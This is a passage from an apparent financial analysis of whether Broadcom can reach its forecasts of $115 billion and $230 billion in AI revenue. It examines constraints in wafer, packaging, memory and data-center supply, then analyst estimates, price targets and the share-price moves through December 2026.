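Even if lenders provide the money, Broadcom can reach $115 billion of AI revenue in fiscal 2027 only if its suppliers deliver enough parts and its customers have powered data centers to put the chips in. Tan said in September that Broadcom had secured supply for both forecast years, but he also gave supply as a reason the forecast was not higher.

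### How supply can be both secured and short

The two statements are about different amounts. Broadcom has secured parts for the $115 billion it forecasts, but its customers want more than that.

An accelerator needs all of its parts, so the scarcest one limits how many can be finished. If Broadcom can get wafers for 110 accelerators, memory for 105 and substrates for 100, it can finish only 100. According to StatementDog, Tan told Jim Schneider of Goldman Sachs that each part might become the bottleneck at a different time.

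Broadcom's purchase commitments support the word "secured". On May 3 they totaled $128.1 billion for fiscal 2027 and 2028. If AI revenue meets the forecast and sales of other chips stay flat, the chips sold in those two years would cost about $125 billion to make at the August quarter's gross margin, or about $140 billion if all additional revenue earned a gross margin of only 60 percent. Four months before Tan announced the 2028 forecast, Broadcom had therefore committed to buying at least nine tenths of what it would need under these assumptions. However, the commitments require Broadcom to pay but don't ensure that suppliers will deliver on time, and some of the purchases may be for products to be sold after fiscal 2028.

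### Wafers and advanced packaging

A wafer is a disc of silicon on which a factory makes many chips at once. TSMC, a Broadcom supplier, makes most of the world's leading-edge wafers, which have the smallest circuits.

TSMC told analysts on October 15 that demand for AI chips exceeded supply and that supply would be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*. Chip-making equipment was also scarce. Yicai reported that C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, said customers kept raising their requests, so he couldn't tell whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow. On November 23, TSMC executive Cliff Hou attended a meeting that Taiwan's premier had called to support confidence in the economy. DIGITIMES reported TSMC's message that advanced capacity was still short of demand.

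Most of the new capacity will come too late for fiscal 2027. A leading-edge wafer takes months to process, and packaging and testing take more time, so a plant that opens in the summer of 2027 can add little to Broadcom's sales by October.

| New capacity | Planned start | When it could help Broadcom |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling of TSMC's 2-nanometer output | During 2027 | Fiscal 2027 and 2028 |
| TSMC's second Arizona plant | Third quarter of 2027 | Mainly fiscal 2028 |
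| TSMC's additional 3-nanometer plant in Tainan | First half of 2028 | Late fiscal 2028 at the earliest |
| Broadcom's substrate plant in Singapore | Fiscal 2027 | Fiscal 2027 and 2028 |

TSMC has moved up the schedule for the Arizona plant and plans 13 wafer and packaging plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad over the next few years, according to the financial site Wallstreetcn's *台积电法说会* (2026). It also plans to invest another $100 billion in the United States (Deutscher, *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure*, 2026). However, plants it has yet to build are unlikely to supply many chips by October 2028.

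박 reported that TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage each year. Broadcom, by contrast, expects its AI revenue to double twice. TSMC will concentrate its expansion on advanced chips, and higher prices will account for some of Broadcom's growth, but Broadcom probably still needs a larger share of the most advanced wafers. That would leave less for Nvidia, phone makers and others. TSMC doesn't publish how it divides its output among customers, so outsiders can't check whether Broadcom has obtained that share.

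TSMC also does much of the advanced packaging that joins processors to their HBM. In July it said packaging capacity was so short that competitors' packaging would help it sell more wafers, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. It planned to spend 10 to 20 percent of its 2026 capital budget of $60 billion to $64 billion, or roughly $6 billion to $13 billion, on packaging, testing, mask making and similar work.

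Packages are also getting bigger, so packaging capacity must grow faster than the number of accelerators. According to Wallstreetcn, TSMC now makes packages five times as large as the area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and is developing versions nine and 14 times as large.

### Substrates, lasers and Broadcom's own factories

Large accelerators need large substrates with many layers of wiring, made by specialist companies such as Ibiden in Japan and Unimicron in Taiwan. Tan said problems with substrates had led Broadcom to build its own capacity "at scale" in Singapore with partners. Broadcom plans to start using the plant in fiscal 2027, and Kawwas said production would begin "shortly".

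Blayne Curtis asked whether any XPU customer had decided to use the Singapore plant. Tan replied only that the plant would address a key part of the supply bottlenecks. He gave no production volume and didn't say whether the plant's output is part of the supply he called secured. If it is, a slow start would threaten the $115 billion forecast; otherwise, the plant could help Broadcom exceed it.

Broadcom is also making more lasers, which turn electrical signals into light for the optical fibers that connect racks. Kawwas said Broadcom was more than tripling the capacity of its laser factories in the United States and Singapore in a year, and would increase it significantly over the next two. Tan said demand for lasers was quickly outgrowing the industry's supply.

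Switches may be scarce as well. Harlan Sur told Tan that he had heard Tomahawk 6 was "almost sold out". Tan passed the question to Kawwas, who described how widely customers use the switch but didn't address the remark. A shortage of lasers or switches could delay the networking part of the forecast revenue.

Broadcom expected its capital spending to rise from $0.5 billion in the August quarter to $1.4 billion in the November quarter because of these factories. That would be about 4 percent of revenue, up from less than 2 percent. At an annual rate of $5.6 billion, it would still be less than a tenth of what TSMC is spending in 2026. Broadcom can add to the supply of substrates and lasers itself, but it depends on other companies for wafers and memory.

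### High-bandwidth memory and server memory

Only three companies, SK hynix, Samsung and Micron, make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in large volumes. SK hynix said in October that long-term agreements covered more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028 and that the memory shortage could last through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Customers were asking for more than twice as much HBM as SK hynix could ship, according to Nexithon Technologies' *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029* (2026).

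The claim that SK hynix is "sold out" through 2029 is based on a total that includes sales still under negotiation. Even so, the memory shortage is likely to be worst when Broadcom needs its supply to double. In July, SK hynix expected the shortage to peak in 2027, according to TechSpot's *SK Hynix predicts memory crunch will peak in 2027* (2026).

This is consistent with what Tan has said, since Broadcom may be among the 14 customers with long-term agreements. But it suggests that Broadcom will find it hard to get much more HBM for 2027 than it has already secured, so Tan may have little room to raise the forecast even if customers want more chips. Nvidia faces the same shortage and, according to Nexithon Technologies, cut Vera Rubin's memory bandwidth by 13 percent so that more of the available HBM would qualify.

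Customers must also find ordinary server memory for the general-purpose processors that work alongside the accelerators. Tan said Broadcom doesn't necessarily supply this memory. Customers can't use their accelerators without it, and Millward reported that the shortage can delay deployment.

Industry sources cited in *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (Han, 2026) said that by August 2026 memory makers had finished much of their negotiation over who would get their 2027 output. Google and Meta should be in a good position because they already buy server memory for their existing data centers. Anthropic's position is less clear. Its June financing paid for complete racks, but its October financing covers only accelerators and networking, so Anthropic or a partner must obtain the memory separately.

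### Land, power and finished buildings

Tan was most definite about data center sites, saying that the availability of land, power and buildings "dictates specific timing of when this capacity gets deployed". Because construction takes so long, Broadcom checks what each customer has ready before relying on that customer's plans.

TSMC became more concerned about power during 2026. In January it considered its own wafer supply the main bottleneck, because the large cloud companies had planned their power five or six years earlier, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. In June, Wei named both power and chip capacity as the main bottlenecks, DIGITIMES reported. "We are trying not to become the bottleneck," he said that day (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). In October TSMC said it had sent a team to the United States to inspect power supplies and data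 center construction.

TSMC said demand still exceeded supply after it allowed for construction, power and customers' finances. It has good reason to check carefully, because it would be left with idle factories if customers had exaggerated their needs. But it was also trying to calm investors during a fall in chip stocks. Its estimate also covers the whole industry. If Anthropic's data centers were late, TSMC could sell the wafers to another chip company, while Broadcom would have to wait for Anthropic or find another buyer for its TPUs.

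Data center construction in the United States was well behind schedule in mid-2026. ServerNews' *TSMC направляет «разведчиков» в США* (2026) cites a June report that work had begun on only half of the data centers due to start operating that year. A large data center not started by June was very unlikely to open by December, so many of the delayed projects will compete with those planned for 2027 for equipment, workers and grid connections. The figure doesn't show how many of the delayed data centers were for Broadcom's customers.

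Local opposition is more likely to affect data center capacity planned for 2028 and later, because sites that will open in 2027 should already have their permits. In September the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centers, voted to pause new applications, the trade publication DCD reported.

Tan's plans would require room for 6 gigawatts of Anthropic's TPUs by the end of 2027, including the gigawatt for 2026. The five Fluidstack sites and the TeraWulf campus in Kentucky have room for about 1.8 gigawatts, and part of the Kentucky campus won't open until 2028. That leaves more than 4 gigawatts to place in Google's data centers, at the sites Theseus is to build, or elsewhere. Any large new building meant to hold TPUs in 2027 should already be well under construction.

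Anthropic's order for 1.7 gigawatts of gas-fired generators suggests it doesn't expect the grid to provide enough electricity in time. The generators could supply only about a third of the 5 gigawatts planned for 2027, and some may not be available until late 2028.

OpenAI's 1.3 gigawatts for 2027 should be easier to place, partly because Microsoft can install some of the chips in its own data centers. A Jalapeño rack draws about 80 kilowatts, half as much as a GB300 rack, so it should fit in more existing buildings. The 5 gigawatts for 2028 should be harder to place, because OpenAI and its partners would need to have many of the buildings under construction during 2027, when OpenAI may still be raising money for the chips.

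### What late buildings would do to Broadcom's revenue

A delay in finishing a data center would not reduce Broadcom's revenue at first, because Broadcom records a sale when the customer takes control of the chips, not when the customer installs them.

Customers have good reason not to accept chips before they can use them, though. Anthropic's lease costs roughly $7 billion a year per gigawatt. If rent were due from delivery, six idle months would cost $3.5 billion per gigawatt and use up a tenth of the five-year lease. Anthropic would try to postpone deliveries to avoid this, and Broadcom might agree to keep a customer it expects to buy far more in 2028.

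A two-month delay to half of the shipments due in September and October 2027 would move about $11 billion of AI revenue into fiscal 2028, leaving about $104 billion for fiscal 2027. Until those chips shipped, Broadcom would hold unsold stock that cost about $4 billion to make, nearly as much as its entire inventory in August 2026. Both estimates assume that AI revenue would otherwise grow at a steady rate to reach the forecasts.

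The $11 billion would count toward fiscal 2028. But if half of the shipments due in the last two months of that year were also two months late, about $25 billion would move into fiscal 2029. Fiscal 2028 revenue would then be about $14 billion below the $230 billion forecast, even if no customer canceled an order.

Broadcom could lose the sale if the delay were longer. If the next TPU improved on v8i as much as Google says v8i improves on Ironwood, a customer with an unfinished building would have a strong reason to wait for the newer chip. Unless its contracts protected it, Broadcom would then have to sell the older chips to someone else or write down their value.

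## How investors and analysts judged the results

The results Broadcom reported on September 2 were very close to what analysts had expected. Revenue was slightly above the average of their published estimates, and the company's revenue guidance for the next quarter was slightly below their average forecast. The shares nevertheless fell the next day, and by early December they were about a third below their June record.

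The consensus figure for software below comes from SiliconANGLE, and the others come from Reuters.

| | Broadcom | Consensus | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, August quarter | $29.59 billion | $29.36 billion | +0.8% |
| Non-GAAP earnings per share | $3.32 | $3.24 | +2.5% |
| Software revenue | $8.75 billion | $8.82 billion | −0.8% |
| Revenue guidance, November quarter | $34.8 billion | $35.03 billion | −0.7% |
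| AI revenue guidance, November quarter | $21.7 billion | $21.33 billion | +1.7% |

Data firms poll different analysts, so there is no single consensus. Hargreaves Lansdown, a British investment platform, put the consensus for November-quarter revenue at $34.9 billion, Newsquawk's *Broadcom Inc. (AVGO) Q3 2026 (USD)* put it at $35.05 billion, and StockStory's *Why Broadcom (AVGO) Stock Is Nosediving* (2026) put it at $35.2 billion. Broadcom's guidance was below all three, by $0.1 billion to $0.4 billion.

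The shortfall came entirely from products other than AI chips. Expected total revenue minus expected AI revenue was $13.7 billion for software and other chips, while Broadcom's guidance left only $13.1 billion. The AI guidance beat expectations, so the figures don't support Reuters's description of the revenue guidance as a sign that intense competition could limit Broadcom's gains from custom processors.

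### From the release to the next day's trading

Broadcom's shares closed at about $367 on September 2, before the results came out. They fell more than 6 percent after hours because of the revenue guidance, then began to rise during the call when Tan gave the forecasts for 2027 and 2028, 许 reported. Other outlets reported after-hours losses of 2, 3 or 5 percent, probably because they checked the price at different times. By the end of the evening the shares were roughly flat at $364, according to Frazer (2026) in *Broadcom Q3 2026*.

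The recovery didn't last, and on the morning of September 3 the shares were down as much as 6.6 percent, at $343, according to Zonebourse's *Broadcom dévisse, les perspectives n'enthousiasment pas les analystes*. Around noon, StockStory reported a price of $352.18, down 4.2 percent, a loss of more than $70 billion in market value. By contrast, the S&P 500 gained 1.1 percent that day and Nvidia 1.8 percent, Veiga (2026) reported in *Tech stocks lead a rally on Wall Street as bond yields ease*.

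Published figures leave the closing price uncertain. *Options Defend Into the Print as Broadcom Drops 7.8% on the Week* (Hillerberg, 2026) lists declines that would put the September 3 close between $355 and $358, but the list is unreliable. It gives declines of 2.5 and 3.4 percent after Broadcom's two previous results, although the shares fell by more than 12 percent after one of them, in June. The midday price is more reliable because *Broadcom's Q3 Beats the Street* (Duprey, 2026) independently reports a 4.4 percent loss at noon.

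The shares soon regained most of the loss. They closed at $361.99 on September 11, then fell 4.8 percent to $344.72 the following Monday, according to *Broadcom (NASDAQ:AVGO) Shares Down 4.8%* (Ryder, 2026).

### Why shares can fall after a record quarter

A share's price reflects the profits that investors expect over many years. On September 2, investors already expected Broadcom's revenue to rise by about 84 percent from a year earlier, so the price accounted for nearly all of the 86 percent increase that Broadcom reported.

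One quarter's profit is also a very small part of what a shareholder buys. Broadcom's earnings of $3.32 per share were less than 1 percent of the share price, and the 8 cents by which they beat consensus was about 0.02 percent. Results move the price mainly when they change what investors expect for later years.

Frazer thought investors had hoped for a higher operating margin than the 66 percent Broadcom forecast for the November quarter, because AI sales were growing much faster than expenses. That is a better explanation than the small revenue shortfall, because a lower margin would also reduce the profit on every later year's sales. Traders gave a more general reason, telling dpa-AFX's *AKTIE IM FOKUS* (2026) that companies with AI ambitions were finding it increasingly hard to keep investors enthusiastic.

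Good results have often disappointed Broadcom's shareholders. Duprey calculates that the shares have lost an average of 1.91 percent on the day after Broadcom beat expectations. When a company beats the published consensus quarter after quarter, investors come to expect it, so a result only slightly above consensus can be less than they hoped for.

### The larger fall in June

Three months earlier, Broadcom's results had caused a much larger fall in its share price. Revenue for the May quarter was $22.19 billion, just below the $22.27 billion analysts expected, and Tan left the 2027 forecast unchanged, according to Reuters' *Broadcom's sales and AI chip forecast comes in below expectations, shares tumble* (2026). Broadcom also forecast $16 billion of AI revenue for the August quarter, below the $16.36 billion analysts expected, according to The Star's *Broadcom’s chip forecast disappoints*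 (2026).

Broadcom's shares lost more than 13 percent after hours. The next day they fell 12.6 percent, from $479.23 to $418.91, after trading as low as $403.01, according to Griffin (2026) in *Broadcom (NASDAQ:AVGO) Trading Down 12.6%*. At one point the fall erased about $300 billion of market value, and other chip stocks fell with it, according to Reuters' *Broadcom set to shed US$300 billion in value* (2026).

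The unchanged 2027 forecast is a more likely cause of the loss than the $0.36 billion shortfall in one quarter's guidance, which is too small to justify a loss of that size. The $100 billion forecast seemed low for the 10 gigawatts Tan planned to ship.

Broadcom later reported $16.7 billion of AI revenue for the August quarter, more than analysts had expected in June. On September 2 the shares were still 23 percent below their price before the June results. This may help explain why they fell less in September, since investors were already less optimistic. September's AI guidance, unlike June's, was also above consensus, and Tan raised the longer-term forecast.

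### Analysts' estimates for fiscal 2027 and 2028

Tan's $115 billion was higher than his own earlier forecast but lower than some analysts already expected.

| | AI revenue, fiscal 2027 | AI revenue, fiscal 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Deutsche Bank, June | $125 billion | $190 billion |
| JPMorgan, shortly before the September results | More than $130 billion | – |
| Broadcom's management, September 2 | About $115 billion | $230 billion |

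Management's forecast was $10 billion below Deutsche Bank's estimate for 2027 and $40 billion above the bank's estimate for 2028. The 2028 forecast was less certain, which may be why the shares recovered during the call and fell again the next morning.

Hargreaves Lansdown calculated that analysts' consensus for total revenue in fiscal 2028 would have to rise by $30 billion to $40 billion to match the new outlook. If the additional revenue earned a gross margin of 60 percent and Broadcom's expenses didn't change, earnings per share would rise by about $3 to $4. The share price fell on September 3, so many investors must have either already expected that much revenue or doubted that Broadcom would achieve it.

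The optimists think spending on custom chips will come on top of spending on GPUs instead of replacing it. Morgan Stanley and Wedbush both took that view after the results, according to Tiger Brokers' *Broadcom's Stunning AI Chip Forecast Dwarfs Short-Term Revenue Miss*. If they are right, Broadcom can reach its forecast without taking much business from Nvidia.

Skeptical analysts have mostly questioned Broadcom's share of the AI chip business rather than demand for the chips. Macquarie, for example, forecasts that Broadcom will earn a shrinking share of TPU revenue. In September, Reuters cited a similar reason for caution: Google's August custom-chip deal with Marvell, which could give Google a Marvell stake worth up to $12.2 billion. Reuters also mentioned Broadcom's strained supply chain. In July, Broadcom had signed a memorandum of understanding with Samsung, worth more than $200 billion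 over several years, to depend less on any one manufacturer.

### Price targets and the banks behind them

A price target is the share price an analyst expects, usually within about twelve months. Several banks lowered their targets before the December results but still recommended the shares.

| Bank | Previous target | New target | Above the November 30 price of $327.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | $540 | $460 | 41% |
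| Mizuho | $530 | $475 | 45% |
| UBS | $470 | $425 | 30% |

EconoTimes reported the cuts by Goldman Sachs and UBS. Hillerberg reported Mizuho's December 2 cut and put the average target of all analysts at $519.

These cuts to price targets are weak evidence about AI revenue. Analysts typically set a target by multiplying a company's expected earnings by the price investors are paying per dollar of earnings at similar companies. If chip stocks fall, the target falls too, even if the analyst expects Broadcom to sell just as many chips. The high average target is also weak evidence, because analysts often take weeks to revise their targets after a share price drops.

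Some of the banks also have business with Broadcom. Morgan Stanley is one of the three banks arranging October's loans for Anthropic's chips. Five weeks after that deal was announced, it made Broadcom its preferred chip stock, with a price target of $505. American rules require banks to separate research from deal-making, and there is no evidence that the financing influenced the recommendation. But a bank that earns fees from Broadcom's growth has less reason to publish doubts about the company, so its detailed estimates, which others can compare with reported results, deserve more weight than its "buy" rating.

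### The decline to early December

Broadcom's record close was about $481, on June 2, the day before the June results. The price on November 30 was 32 percent lower.

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Event |
|---|---|---|
| June 2 | About $481 | Record close |
| June 4 | $418.91 | Day after the May-quarter results |
| September 2 | About $367 | Last close before the August-quarter results |
| September 3 | $352.18 at midday | Day after the results |
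| September 29 | $360.38 during trading | |
| November 13 | $347.01 | A week before the report of Google's order cut |
| November 30 | $327.08 | |
| December 4 | $317.18 | Sell-off in chip stocks |

每日经济新闻's *博通股价上涨3.1%，报360.38美元/股，总市值报1.72万亿美元* (2026) reported a share price of $360.38 on September 29. About three quarters of the stock's decline from its record high to November 30 came before the September results, so most of it can't be a reaction to the $115 billion and $230 billion forecasts. During the summer, investors worried that MediaTek would take TPU orders from Broadcom, and November's report that Google had cut its order made that worry more specific. Hillerberg also mentions Broadcom's dependence on a few customers and its guarantees for Anthropic's chips.

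Some of the movement in Broadcom's share price had little to do with the company. The shares fell 7.8 percent on December 4, but AMD fell 8 percent that day and two smaller chip companies fell slightly more, according to Hillerberg.

Interest rates also matter, because investors pay less for distant profits when safe bonds yield more. Investors who want a return of 9 percent a year from a company whose profits will grow by 5 percent a year forever will pay 25 times next year's profit. If they want 9.5 percent, they will pay only about 22 times, or 11 percent less. The yield on ten-year US government bonds was 4.20 percent at the start of 2026 and 4.77 percent on September 3, according to Veiga, and 每日经济新闻 reported 5.27 percent in late September. Yields were not the only influence on the price, though, since Broadcom traded at about $360 a day after that report.

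Few investors are betting outright that Broadcom's shares will fall. Hillerberg put short interest, the shares that investors have borrowed and sold in the hope of buying them back for less, at 1.24 percent of those available for trading. Options traders seemed more cautious, with 1.13 puts, which gain value when the shares fall, for every call, which gains value when they rise. But shareholders also buy puts as insurance before results, so the ratio doesn't show that most investors expected bad news on December 9.

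### What a price of $327 implies about the forecast

At $327, Broadcom's shares trade at about 25 times annualized August-quarter earnings, but only about 11 times the $30 in earnings per share that Tan expects the company to exceed in fiscal 2028. The gap suggests that investors are not certain of the $30 or do not expect profits to keep growing after that.

The price alone can't show how much they doubt it. Suppose investors want a return of 10 percent a year and plan to sell the shares in two years. To pay $327 today, they must expect a price of about $396 then, ignoring dividends. Each of these combinations gives that price:

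| Expected earnings per share, fiscal 2028 | Price per dollar of earnings in two years | AI revenue those earnings would need |
|---|---|---|
| $30.00 | $13.20 | About $230 billion |
| $24.00 | $16.50 | About $180 billion |
| $19.80 | $20.00 | About $137 billion |

The revenue figures are calculated assuming a 63 percent operating margin and no growth in Broadcom's other businesses. An investor who believes the whole forecast could still refuse to pay more than $327 because AI spending might collapse in 2029. Another might expect AI revenue to be 40 percent below the forecast but think sales would hold up afterward. Both would pay the same price, so it's impossible to tell from the price which view is more common.

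Hillerberg's price-to-earnings ratio of 15.6 is probably based on analysts' forecasts, although the article calls it a ratio to trailing earnings, so it doesn't show what investors think of past profits. At a share price of $317.18, it implies earnings of about $20 a share, well above the $13.28 that four quarters like the one that ended in August would produce. If the forecasts are for fiscal 2027 and assume a 66 percent operating margin, they imply roughly $130 billion of AI revenue, so Broadcom could meet its own $115 billion forecast and still fall short of analysts' expectations.

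Sudden share price moves after specific news are easier to interpret than the price itself. The 11 percent fall after the report of Google's order cut erased about $180 billion of market value, based on the share price a week earlier. Even losing $18 billion of revenue in 2027 would reduce Broadcom's gross profit by only about $11 billion. Investors must therefore have lowered their expectations for several later years, or become less willing to rely on Tan's description of what customers plan to buy. They may have overreacted, but the fall shows how much of Broadcom's value depends on orders that customers have not yet placed.
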